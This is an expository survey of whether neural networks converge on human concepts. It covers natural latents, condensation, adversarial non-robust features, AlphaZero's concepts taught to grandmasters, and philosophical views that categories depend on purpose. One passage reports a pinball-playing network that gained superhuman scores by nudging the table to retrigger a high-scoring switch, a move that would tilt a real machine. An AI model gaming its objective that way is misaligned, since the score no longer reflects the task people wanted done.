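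Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that the information is present. If Bob simply stores X₁, every natural latent is a function of what he has stored, just as a photograph of a forest contains the information that there are trees in it. Freiesleben's and Yetman's conditions also require the information to affect what the network does, which the theorem does not address.

The 2025 theorem also doesn't limit how hard the translation may be. Chan and colleagues raised this objection to Wentworth's earlier results, using an example from cryptography. Some scrambling functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, so a scrambled message can contain all the information in the original and still be unreadable. Wentworth agreed, and replied that this problem had become his main line of work.

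Wentworth and Lorell give a reason to expect networks to go further. A natural latent is a function of every other mediating latent, so it is the smallest variable that explains the link between the parts. A system that has to predict one part from the other, while passing on only a little information, should therefore tend to use it. They present this as an intuition about what training favours. It has the same gap as the reasoning behind the β-VAE, since limiting information does not by itself favour a form that people would recognise.

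The theorem also does not show that any given human concept is a natural latent. Many datasets have none. An exact natural latent requires a quantity that each of the two parts of the data determines on its own, and that leaves the parts independent once we know it. Some natural latents are also of no interest to anyone. For example, the number printed on both halves of a raffle ticket is a natural latent over the halves, since you can read it from either half and the halves may have nothing else in common.

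The theorem's most practical use so far is to guide people who study the inside of networks. If a researcher finds activations in Bob's network that explain the link between the first 100 numbers and the next 100, those activations must approximately encode the bias of Alice's die, however messy the rest of the network is. But according to *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, everyday concepts such as *car* and *tree* will probably need more complicated structures built from several natural latents.

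### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation is an attempt to describe such structures. In *Condensation*, Demski (2025) explains it using the example of an information desk. The clerk keeps a set of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks one or more questions, the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that the clerk fetches as little text as possible, whichever questions the visitor asks.

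Kirchner's dataset illustrates good organisation. With three words, it contains four bits of information: one for the shared topic and one for each word's choice within that topic. If each notebook holds one complete word, a visitor who asks about the first two words receives the topic twice, for a total of four bits, although the two words together contain only three. With a separate notebook for the topic, tagged with all three words, the visitor receives only three bits. The best arrangement therefore gives the topic, which people would also pick out as a concept, its own notebook.

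Eisenstat proved that if two sets of notebooks both come close to the minimum for every question, they organise the information in roughly the same way. More precisely, for any group of words, the notebooks tagged with every word in the group, and possibly others, contain roughly the same information in both sets. Gillen and Chiang showed in *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* (2026) that the agreement between natural latents is a special case, in which a single notebook with every tag holds all the shared information. Condensation can also handle hierarchies. In one of their examples, points fall into four clusters, the clusters form two groups, and each cluster and each group has a separate variable for its centre.

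According to Demski, Eisenstat finds Wentworth's approach too objective and wants to explain what minds have in common without assuming one correct way to represent the world. Demski adds that Eisenstat's mathematics doesn't yet reflect this aim, because under the right conditions it does single out one correct set of variables, apart from relabelling.

Those conditions are hard to meet. Some data have no arrangement that comes close to the ideal, and the theory ignores how much computation is needed. Eisenstat (2026), in *Research Directions in Condensation*, describes a picture of a tree, with one variable for the tree's overall shape and another for the details of a branch. His current conditions require that an observer can recover the tree's shape without looking at the branch, which is possible only if the branch is much smaller than the tree. In other cases, he expects each variable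 in one model to correspond to a few variables in the other rather than to exactly one.

Kirchner appears to have been the first to compute the condensation score for features of real language models. The study compared features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary, with features from principal component analysis and with random directions. On the opening words of children's stories, the autoencoder's features scored best and random directions scored worst. In a task where GPT-2 small, an early language model, had to recognise a repeated word from a pool of 50, principal component analysis scored better than the autoencoder. Kirchner did not test the prediction that matters for convergence, which is that two sets of features with good scores agree with each other.

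### Objections and replies

Chan and colleagues object that all the definitions depend on how one divides the world into variables. Take two particles on a line, and suppose we know that both are on the left or both are on the right. If the variables are the two positions, both contain the information about which side the particles are on. But a physicist could equally well describe the system by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. Then only the centre of mass contains that information, and the two variables have nothing in common. Higgins and colleagues faced the same problem when a symmetry group could be split in more than one way.

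Wentworth replied that physics strongly favours one way of dividing the world. Things mostly affect their immediate neighbours, so variables should correspond to local patches of space and time. In his view, describing a single patch differently changes nothing, and a description that mixes distant patches is artificial. Erik Jenner objected that it seems perfectly reasonable to describe many particles by their centre of mass and each particle's distance from it. Wentworth's answer is quite persuasive for vision, because eyes and cameras sample the world patch by patch, but less so for a medical record or a page of text, where it is not obvious what the patches would be.

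A second problem is how to separate concepts from one another. Any patch of a spinning gear is enough to estimate the gear's temperature T and speed of rotation ω, as well as a mixture such as 2T + 3ω, which nobody has a concept for. Chan and colleagues point out that no theorem in the programme explained why minds should use T and ω instead of such mixtures. The 2025 theorem doesn't either, because it treats the pair (T, ω) and any reversible mixture of the two as the same latent. Condensation separates concepts that concern different parts of the data, but temperature and speed both concern the whole gear, so it puts them in the same notebook.

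Soares complained that Wentworth's theorems held only for infinitely many variables, whereas the world contains only finitely many windows. An early result, the telephone theorem, has a related weakness. It shows that information passed along an endless chain, as in the children's game of telephone, either survives perfectly or disappears in the limit. But Chan and colleagues observe that the speed of a gear matters to someone a few feet away and is lost in noise long before it reaches another galaxy, so the useful abstractions lie well short of the limit. Wentworth accepted this criticism and later said that the finite case was harder than he had expected. The 2025 theorem partly addresses the criticism, since it holds for two finite pieces of data and has an explicit error bound.

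Soares also argued that one of the programme's main theorems assumed what most needed explaining. The theorem assumes that a small summary of the data exists and derives what the probabilities must then look like, but it does not explain why the world so often allows small summaries. In their exchange, Wentworth agreed that this was a large gap. He also withdrew a remark that abstractability was "basically proven", after Chan and colleagues noted that the proofs did not address the number of variables in a summary. *Natural Latents* does not explain why small summaries are so often possible either, because its results assume that a natural latent already exists.

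Soares raises the most damaging objection to the convergence claim. He suspects that if we define natural abstractions loosely enough to include windows, there will be a great many of them, and which ones a mind uses will depend heavily on its architecture, training and goals. One reply is that capable minds could still learn each other's concepts when they need them, just as someone who has never seen snow learns what it is from a few examples. That would make translation possible, but it wouldn't make a network learn human concepts unprompted, as many people hope it will.

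All this makes experiments important. In 2023, Chan and colleagues were worried that there had been no major ones almost two years after Wentworth announced the project. He replied that he had run some simple checks on networks that recognize handwritten digits, and that he wanted to get the theory right before producing evidence to convince others.

### Temperature, trees, chairs and fairness

Temperature is the strongest candidate for a natural abstraction. In a gas at equilibrium, every sizeable chunk gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and distant chunks are close to independent once we know the temperature, so both conditions hold approximately. The everyday human concept matches this quantity less closely. Metal feels colder than wood at the same temperature, and people needed thermometers and a good deal of physics to arrive at the quantity that meets these conditions.

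*Tree* is also plausible, though less clear-cut. A single carbon atom could come from a tree or a dog, so redundancy fails for very small parts. It holds better for larger parts, since a twig or a leaf is usually enough to recognise a tree. It holds better still across a forest, where examining one oak helps predict what the others are like. *Oak* is probably a stronger candidate than *tree* in this respect, because oaks share their ancestry and much of their DNA, while many separate lineages of plants evolved tall woody trunks.

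Whether a network has reason to learn the concept of a chair depends largely on whether people are part of what it has to predict. Two chairs from the same factory share a design, and either is enough to work it out. But an office chair, a beanbag and a throne have little in common except that people sit on them. A network that has to predict what people do in a room would have good reason to group them together, whereas one that has to predict how objects burn might group a wooden throne with a wardrobe.

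*Fairness* is the hardest case for this view. Two people can agree on every fact about how an inheritance was divided, and on what each heir will say about it, and still disagree about whether the division was fair. So making the same predictions would not give them the same concept. A network trained on human conversation would probably need a variable for what people call fair, and it might need several, since some people mean equal shares and others mean shares based on need or merit. Wentworth is less sure that human values are natural abstractions than he is about the things people value.

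## The view that networks rely on predictive features people do not use

Many image classifiers change their answers when a picture is altered in ways that people cannot see. In a well-known example that Freiesleben discusses, a network correctly labelled a photograph of a panda, then labelled it a gibbon after researchers added noise too faint for people to notice. Researchers call such altered pictures adversarial examples. If the world led people and networks to the same concepts, a network that recognises pandas as reliably as people do should not change its answer because of such noise.

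At first, many researchers regarded adversarial examples as flaws caused by chance patterns in the training data or by the odd geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues at MIT argued instead that networks learn real patterns in photographs that predict the label but that people do not perceive. An invisible change to a picture can reverse such a pattern and so change the network's answer.

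### Useful features and robust ones

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ.

In other words, the feature tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is γ-robustly useful if it still predicts the label after the worst permitted change δ to each picture:

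E[inf_{δ∈Δ(x)} y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ.

Here Δ(x) is the set of permitted changes, usually those too small for people to notice. A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. Furriness is probably robust, since changes too small to notice won't make a furry dog look hairless.

Ordinary training rewards usefulness and ignores robustness. Ilyas and colleagues analyse this with a mathematical model in which each class follows a bell curve, and a small example shows the effect. Suppose each picture yields two independent measurements, a and b. In the two classes, a averages +1 and −1, with a standard deviation of 1, while b averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of only 0.05. The best classifier weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance, so it computes

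a + 40b

and chooses the first class if the result is positive. On its own, a gives the right answer 84% of the time and b gives it 98% of the time. But someone who can't see differences smaller than 0.3 would notice only a. A typical member of the first class, with a = 1 and b = 0.1, scores 5. If b drops by 0.2, which this person can't see, the score becomes −3 and the classifier gives the wrong answer.

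If accuracy is the only goal, the classifier should use b. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, in their model, the classifier is vulnerable because the distances that matter in the data don't match the distances that limit the permitted changes. Training the classifier to withstand such changes makes it rely less on features like b, which reduces its accuracy in this model.

### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

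Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain such features. They first trained a network in the normal way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then built a new training set. For each photograph, they picked a target class, made an imperceptible change that led the network to assign the photograph to that class, and replaced the label with the target. A person might see an ordinary dog labeled "cat". They trained a second network on these altered photographs alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. They also repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a subset of the ImageNet photograph collection.

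| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, fixed target class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% on CIFAR-10. The result with fixed target classes is more surprising, although the accuracy is lower. In that version every dog received the same wrong label, say "cat", so ears and snouts reliably predicted the wrong label in training. A network that had learned only from ears and snouts would call real dogs cats and score close to zero on the test, because only the invisible changes connected the training labels to the right answers.

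This is also why noise can't explain the result. Suppose the first network had relied on patterns that occurred in its training photographs by chance. The invisible changes would then have contained those patterns, and the second network would have learned them. But the patterns wouldn't have helped it with new photographs, so its accuracy would have been no better than guessing.

Two further results support this explanation. Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, which is hard to explain if each network has its own random flaws. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-target pictures and found that the architectures that learned most from them were also fooled most often by the original adversarial examples. They also made a training set that contained, as far as possible, only the features used by a network trained to resist invisible changes.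 Ordinary training on this set produced a much more robust network. It was less accurate on ordinary photographs, as we would expect if the missing features were useful.

### The published replies

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to comment. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, both sceptical at first, independently reproduced the wrong-label experiment, and that no replication attempt failed.

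Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, looked for another way the second network could have learned. An invisible change towards "cat" might make a dog's visible features slightly more catlike, and a network could learn from that. He found that this explains a small part of the accuracy with random target classes, but found no evidence of it with fixed ones.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that do not fool other networks and do not help a new network learn. So some adversarial examples are flaws in one particular classifier. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*. They explained that they had meant only that useful features cause some of the vulnerability, so fixing the flaws would not remove all of it.

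*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) objects that the second network in the original experiment might have copied what the first had learned from correct labels. Wallace trained a network on unaltered pictures whose labels were all wrong, and it still did well on correctly labelled ones. The wrong labels were another network's mistakes, and mistakes can reveal what a network has learned. Engstrom and colleagues accept this description and say that it fits their hypothesis. The second network could copy only the features contained in the invisible changes, and copying them would not have helped with ordinary photographs unless they were useful. This answers the objection, although the second network did not discover the features unaided.

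These experiments used image classifiers from the 2010s, and the percentages may not carry over to newer, much larger networks. Researchers are also still proposing other causes of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, so the features overlap. If overlap alone caused a particular network's errors, those errors would not be evidence of invisible patterns in the photographs.

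### Snow, pinball and Clever Hans

The classifier that recognised wolves by the snow relied on a feature that people can easily see, but snow predicts "wolf" only where photographers happened to find wolves in snow. Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a feature like this, which works on the dataset but fails elsewhere. A non-robust feature, by contrast, may work well on new, unaltered photographs but fails when someone deliberately makes a tiny change to the image.

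A feature can be predictive within a dataset and still be an artifact of it. The experiment with wrong labels does not rule this out, because the test photographs came from the same collections as the training photographs. If some cameras left a faint trace in most of the ship pictures, the trace would predict "ship" in the test too, but would be useless in pictures from another camera. Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer argued in the Distill discussion that non-robust features are a special case of networks relying on superficial correlations. Freiesleben is more optimistic and thinks the features often work on other natural images too. Testing this would require photographs from a different source.

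*Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge 2024) compares shortcuts to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from his trainer. One of the paper's examples is a network that got superhuman scores in a pinball video game. An analysis of which parts of the screen influenced the network's moves showed that the flippers did not. The network moved the ball next to a high-scoring switch and nudged the table so that the ball kept triggering it, which would make a real pinball machine tilt and end the turn.

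A feature can also predict an outcome reliably without playing the causal role a user might assume. Freiesleben mentions a loan classifier that would approve an applicant who bought a bird. Even if people with more pets are more likely to repay their loans, buying a pet does not make anyone more creditworthy.

### Real patterns or lens flare

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, considers whether science should use non-robust features if some of them work on new data of all kinds, and connects this question with Goodman's puzzle about *grue*. Goodman called a predicate projectible if its past instances support predictions about new cases, which is true of "green" but not of "grue". Non-robust features fall outside the inborn sense of similarity that Quine credited to evolution, almost by definition. Quine argued that people have reason to trust that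 sense, but his argument does not rule out other projectible properties. Buckner concludes that a feature no human can see might still be projectible, and that networks may give science a different starting point from the one evolution provided.

Researchers disagree about how alien such features are. Buckner cites experiments by Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone, in which people guessed, well above chance, which labels networks had given to adversarial images. But many of the images were nonsense images with patterns that people could see. Boge objects that such cases are a selected subset and do not explain all the ways networks fail.

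Buckner's main contribution is to add a third possibility besides real patterns and noise. A feature could be an artefact, a regular pattern produced by the interaction between an instrument and the world. Lens flare, for example, appears predictably when a camera points towards a bright light, but there is no ring of light in the scene. Artefacts can be informative. The pitch of a train's horn seems to drop as the train passes, although the horn has not changed, and weather forecasters use the same effect to measure speed.

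Buckner's most mathematical example is the Gibbs phenomenon. When smooth waves are added together to approximate a signal that jumps suddenly between two values, the sum overshoots near the jump. Adding more waves squeezes the overshoot closer to the jump, but no finite number removes it. The overshoot shows where the jump is but misrepresents the height of the signal there. In the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Buckner applies this to recordings of the heart. The overshoot may help someone time the heartbeat, but it could lead to serious mistakes if an engineer used the recorded voltage to calibrate a pacemaker. Whether it counts as an artefact to remove therefore depends partly on the purpose.

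Buckner points out that many animals and some people have four types of colour receptor instead of three. A bird with four may see a striking patch in another bird's plumage that is real but that most people lack the receptors to detect. Networks could have a similar advantage in protein folding, where long-range patterns among many amino acids determine a molecule's shape. The first version of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's network for this task, beat the best existing models on 40 of 43 test proteins. Buckner speculates that it used features similar to the non-robust ones in images, though he offers this only as an illustration.

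Researchers can't use accuracy to tell which features are artefacts, because artefacts can be predictive too. Buckner wants a theory that classifies the features and identifies the conditions that produce each kind. Researchers already have such a theory for one artefact, the checkerboard patterns that early image generators produced. They traced the patterns to a particular processing step and found ways to reduce them. Until a more general theory exists, Buckner recommends triangulation, in which researchers analyse the same data with very different methods and give more credence to features that appear repeatedly. The five architectures that learned from the altered pictures provide some evidence of this kind, but they all trained in much the same way on the same pictures, so they may share artefacts.

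Goh (2019) made a start on the classification in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, which describes "contaminated" features that mix a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one. Buckner compares these with *grue* and would discard them, because the robust part alone predicts at least as well. But contaminated features can't explain the results from training on wrong labels. An invisible change would reverse only the useless part, so a network trained on the fixed-target pictures would connect the useful part with the wrong class and fail the test.

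### States that do some of a concept's work

A network may respond to these features, and to familiar properties, in a way that resembles using a concept, whatever the features turn out to be. Boge asks when responding in this way would amount to having a concept. He adopts a modest standard that some animals can meet. For example, a dog might treat a second dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, and a third dog always as a threat. The first dog plausibly has separate concepts of the other two and of the two roles, because it can combine them in different ways. Concepts in this sense are fairly stable, but experience can revise them and link them to further concepts.

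Boge thinks that current networks have something less than concepts, which he calls functional concept proxies. A state is a proxy for a set of tasks if it plays all the causal roles of a concept in those tasks but not in at least one other task.

Boge illustrates this with a network that generates pictures. David Bau and colleagues found units whose activity matched the presence of trees, and when they switched these units off, trees disappeared from the pictures. The units would therefore pass both of Freiesleben's tests. But the network also had units that produced greyish-violet smudges, for instance in pictures of bedrooms. Boge argues that nobody who understood what a bed is would learn to associate beds with smudges, so the network had probably learned only correlations between pixels. He rejects the reply that the network had a concept of greyish-violet smudges, which he considers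 contrived.

This argument is inconclusive, because people who know what a bed is can still draw one badly, and whatever produces the smudges may be separate from whatever represents beds. Boge's example from particle physics is stronger. Chang and colleagues trained a network to recognise simulated collisions that produced a hypothetical particle. When they adjusted the data so that the particle's mass no longer distinguished these collisions from others, the network did no better than chance in one version of the task. Something in the network had evidently served the same function as the concept of mass. Yet the network had no concept of particles, scattering or decay, and without these it is hard to see how it could have the physicist's concept of mass.

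Boge leaves the question open. His main objection to saying that networks have concepts is that training towards one fixed goal does not let them enrich a concept with new connections, as people do. He expects the claim to become more reasonable with systems that take several kinds of input.

He also describes the reverse of Clever Hans, the "Actually Smart Hans" problem, in which a network succeeds by tracking a reliable feature that no person has a concept for. Another network, SciNet, shows why such a feature could be hard to detect. It learned to predict a simulated pendulum's position using three internal units. One tracked the damping, one tracked the spring constant and the third was almost inactive. Researchers recognised the two quantities because they could compare the units with terms already in their equations. They would not have known what to compare a unit with if it had tracked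 an unfamiliar quantity.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Researchers can use chess to test whether people can learn a machine's unfamiliar concepts. DeepMind's AlphaZero became stronger than any human player by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many strong correspondences between its internal representations and human chess concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts it had learned that were unfamiliar to people.

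They represented a concept as a direction v in the space of a layer's activations. Before moving, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and prefers one. Schut and colleagues searched for the direction that solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻ for every step t,

where z_t⁺ are the activations after t moves of the preferred continuation and z_t⁻ those after t moves of an inferior one. The concept is therefore more present in the plan that AlphaZero chose than in the plan it rejected. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, leaves most entries at zero and keeps the concept simple. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.

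They then applied two filters. The first tested whether another network could learn each concept. This network was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the full version in less than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct its direction better than patterns from human games could, and it removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

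AlphaZero's activations gave some independent reason to expect new concepts. In one late layer, positions from its own games produced activations that spanned 8,269 dimensions, compared with 7,857 for positions from grandmasters' games. The positions from its games were no more varied themselves, spanning 728 dimensions compared with 730 for the grandmasters'.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The first player improved from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, the second from 4 of 12 to 7 of 12, the third from 3 of 12 to 5 of 12, and the fourth from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Their combined accuracy rose from 25% to 47%. Of the 13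 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king's position, then retreated it to the same square. Without that weakness, a later queen sacrifice would have lost the game. Grandmasters know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, so what was new was combining these ideas in a position where players following human principles would avoid doing so. The player who studied this concept solved 0 of 4 puzzles beforehand and 2 of 4 afterward.

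The gains are encouraging but weak evidence that the players learned these particular concepts. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because of its size, and acknowledge that it may have primed the players to look for more complex and counterintuitive moves in general. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions would have helped separate the two explanations. The study did include such a comparison for the student network, which improved much less when it trained on randomly chosen positions.

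Even if the players learned the concepts, it is unclear whether these are now human concepts in Freiesleben's sense, which requires that someone can also communicate about them. Schut and colleagues found it hard to say what the puzzles for one concept have in common. The filters selected concepts that another network could learn from a few examples, so we can infer little from the results about how many of AlphaZero's other concepts people could learn.

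They also don't show that people could learn the non-robust features in photographs. A chess grandmaster has to learn which arrangements of visible pieces matter, but people can't see any difference between the panda and its altered copy. Buckner mentions specialised training and augmented-reality headsets as ways people might come to grasp such features.

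## The view that categories depend on purposes and data

Anyone who asks whether a network has learned the human concept of something assumes that there is only one. Some philosophers and critics of machine learning doubt this. They think there are many defensible ways to sort the same objects, that people choose among them according to what they need, and that networks often learn human categories because people supplied the data.

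### The ugly duckling theorem

One way to measure how alike two things are is to count the properties they share. In 1969 the physicist Satosi Watanabe published a proof that every pair of distinct things shares the same number of properties, if every logically possible property counts. He called it the theorem of the ugly duckling because, by this measure, an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans.

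Three birds stand in a row, with a duckling on the left, another duckling in the middle and a cygnet on the right. A property amounts to a list of which of these birds have it. Each bird either has it or doesn't, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible properties.

| Property | Left duckling | Middle duckling | Cygnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| is a bird | yes | yes | yes |
| is a duckling | yes | yes | no |
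| is at an end of the row | yes | no | yes |
| is a cygnet or is in the middle | no | yes | yes |
| is on the left | yes | no | no |
| is in the middle | no | yes | no |
| is a cygnet | no | no | yes |
| is a goose | no | no | no |

The two ducklings share two properties, being birds and being ducklings. The left duckling and the cygnet also share two, being birds and being at an end of the row. The middle duckling and the cygnet share being birds and not being at the left end. For any number n of objects, every pair shares exactly 2^(n−2) properties, because each of the other n − 2 objects may or may not have a property that the pair shares.

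The property "is a cygnet or is in the middle" seems contrived, but it is hard to say why without favouring our own vocabulary. Suppose a language has one basic word for that property and another for being at an end of the row. Its speakers would have to define a cygnet as a bird with both properties and a duckling as a bird that lacks at least one of them. Goodman found the same problem with *grue*, and *Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) treats the two puzzles as examples of one kind of relativity.

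Striking the suspicious properties off the list may not help either, according to Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* The philosopher David Armstrong, for example, accepted no negative or "either-or" properties. Blumson argues that Armstrong's account implies that each thing has at most one property, in which case no two different things resemble each other at all. Blumson would rather keep all the properties and give them different weights. In the simplest version, the similarity of a and b is

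s(a, b) = Σ w(P), summed over every property P that a and b share.

If "is a duckling" has a weight of 5 and every other property has a weight of 1, the two ducklings score 6 and the other pairs score 2. A photographer worried about cutting birds off at the edge of the frame might instead give the weight of 5 to "is at an end of the row", and then the left duckling and the cygnet would be the most similar pair.

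The theorem shows that similarity requires weighted properties, but not where the weights come from. Blumson suggests weighting properties by their naturalness, which could be a fact about the world, or by their importance, which usually depends on someone's interests. In a neural network, these property weights come from the architecture, the data and the task, so the theorem amounts to the claim that the network needs an inductive bias.

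### Cedars, lemons and species

John Dupré thinks that the weights depend on purposes. One of his examples in *Disorder* (Dupré 2025) is cedar, which carpenters value because it resists rot and repels moths. In Europe the wood generally comes from the genus *Cedrus*, in the pine family. In the United States, eastern red cedar is a juniper and western red cedar is a cypress. A carpenter choosing wood for outdoor use has good reason to group these trees, even though a botanist has good reason to separate them.

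Dupré uses the Meyer lemon as a counterexample to Putnam's assumption that all lemons share a genetic structure that makes them lemons. The Meyer lemon is a cross between a citron and a hybrid of mandarin and pomelo. It counts as a lemon in ordinary language, but it doesn't share a single genetic essence with every other lemon.

One objection is that natural kinds are supposed to be the categories science uses, not those of cooks and carpenters, and that science has a single purpose, to find the truth. Dupré replies that biologists use more than two dozen concepts of a species. Some are based on evolutionary history and others on ecology, physiology or genetics, and there is no reason to expect them all to give the same boundaries between species.

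Dupré calls his position promiscuous realism. It is promiscuous because it holds that there are "countless legitimate, objectively grounded ways" to classify things, a phrase that the philosopher Robert Wilson quotes in *Promiscuous Realism*, a critique of the view. Dupré is still a realist because he thinks these kinds reflect properties that things have whatever anyone calls them, such as cedar's resistance to rot.

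Dupré's reply to Wilson, also called *Promiscuous Realism* (1996), denies that biology has so many species concepts only because it is unfinished. Evolution, ecology and bodily form are connected, but they need not sort organisms into the same groups. Dupré concedes that the case for a single classification might have been stronger if populations were more often genetically isolated.

If Dupré is right, a network trained to predict which planks will rot should group the three cedars, and a network trained on their DNA should separate them. Each would have learned real categories. A large network trained on many tasks might well learn both groupings, so Dupré's view is compatible with networks learning human concepts. It conflicts only with the idea that there is one correct set of categories to learn.

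### Whose concept?

People's categories vary too. In the World Color Survey, researchers showed 330 colour chips to speakers of 110 unwritten languages and asked for the basic colour term for each chip. They interviewed about 24 speakers per language, according to *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals*. Most of these languages have two to six basic colour terms, whereas English has 11. Italian has two terms, *azzurro* and *blu*, for the range that English speakers call blue.

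Even speakers of the same language may not agree on colour terms. Lindsey, Brown and colleagues (2016) studied the Hadza, a hunter-gatherer people in Tanzania, in *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed*. Hadza speakers left many colours unnamed and showed little consensus about the right term for most colours.

The variation has limits, though. According to *Comparing Distributions of Color Words*, Brent Berlin and Paul Kay compared 20 languages in the 1960s and found that the borders between colour terms tend to fall in roughly the same places. Lindsey and colleagues found early forms of the same categories in how individual Hadza speakers used their colour terms. *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals* reports a laboratory experiment in which volunteers saw a few colours labelled in an invented language and extended the labels to other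 colours. As the invented terms passed from person to person, they came to resemble those in real languages.

People's shared visual system, as well as the world itself, may explain why languages agree in how they divide colours. *The Biological Basis of a Universal Constraint on Color Naming* connects one of the shared patterns to the cones, the colour receptors in the human eye. Agreement between languages is therefore not enough to show that a learner with different sensors would draw the same borders.

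How people name objects can also differ from how they judge the objects' similarity. Barbara Malt and colleagues found that speakers of English, Chinese and Spanish divide household containers, such as bottles and jars, quite differently by name but sort them by similarity in much the same way. Ameel, Storms and colleagues found the same gap between naming and sorting among Dutch-speaking and French-speaking Belgians, who presumably buy many of the same products. A network could match one group's names for containers or the similarity judgments that the groups share, and a single score for "agreement with people" would not show which.

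Occupation and expertise also affect how people classify animals. *Cultural consensus and intracultural diversity in ethnotaxonomy* reports that fishers in one bay near Rio de Janeiro classify fish by form, habitat, price and meat quality, while fishers at a nearby site classify them by behavior. The Piaroa of Colombia use food taboos. *From novice to expert* cites work by James Boster and Jeffrey Johnson, who found that experts consider both an animal's form and its usefulness when they judge similarity. A network that groups fish by shape might therefore match a museum visitor's categories but not a fisherman's.

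### What networks inherit from people

Most networks learn from photographs, text and labels that people made. The labels convey human categories most directly. Training on Italian labels encourages a network to separate *azzurro* from *blu*, while English labels, which call both colours "blue", encourage it to group them.

Training data still reflects plenty of human influence after the labels are removed. Ordinary cameras record the light that people can see, and microphones mostly record the sounds that people can hear. People photograph what interests them, from angles that suit them, and write about it in the categories of their language. If a network trained on pictures and a network trained on text both group cars together, one explanation is that *car* reflects a division in the world. A more mundane one is that both networks learned from data produced by people who drive, photograph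 and discuss cars.

Even a dataset that combines satellite images, medical scans and protein structures is a record of the world as people measure it, because people designed the instruments and decided where to point them. A defender of universal concepts might expect the quirks of each source to cancel out as engineers add more sources. More variety surely helps, but every source still reflects those human choices.

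Useful categories also change with scale. An optician can treat light as straight rays, but ray optics predicts infinite brightness where rays bunch together, as in the bright lines on the floor of a sunlit pool. Wave theory instead predicts fine fringes there, and physicists need further concepts to relate the two descriptions. The concept *chair* would likewise not help a network trained only on simulated galaxies. These examples are good evidence that concepts depend on the data, but they don't show that two capable learners studying the same things at the same scale would form different concepts.

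Entropy, a central quantity in the physics of gases, also involves a choice. It measures how many microscopic arrangements fit what an observer knows about the gas. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so a physicist has to divide the possibilities into cells before counting them, and the total depends on the size of the cells. This does limited damage to the idea of natural abstractions, because for a fixed amount of gas, smaller cells usually just add a constant to the entropy, and predictions depend on differences in entropy, which stay the same. The choice of what to measure is more serious, because someone who can tell two very similar gases apart will assign a mixture of them a different entropy from someone who can't.

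### The disjunction problem

Even when the data are fixed, it can be unclear which category a network has learned. Fodor's puzzle about dogs and badly lit horses is known as the disjunction problem (a disjunction is an "either-or" statement). If a state is active whenever an A is present, it is also active in the presence of something that is "A or B", because every A is also "A or B".

Suppose a network processes 1,000 pictures, and one of its internal states is active only for the 100 dogs and for 5 horses in poor light. The state classifies 995 pictures correctly if we say it detects dogs, and all 1,000 if we say it detects dogs or badly lit horses. The contrived description therefore correlates better with the state's activity. Such a description always will, because we can add every mistake to the definition of what the state represents, but then no state could misrepresent anything.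 If the collection contains no badly lit horses, the two descriptions fit equally well.

The choice of which cause an inner state represents is just as open. Landau and Keren point out that a dog affects an observer through a chain of events, including a pattern of reflected light and an image on the retina. The observer's inner state correlates with each of these, so correlation alone can't show that it represents the dog rather than the light or the retinal image.

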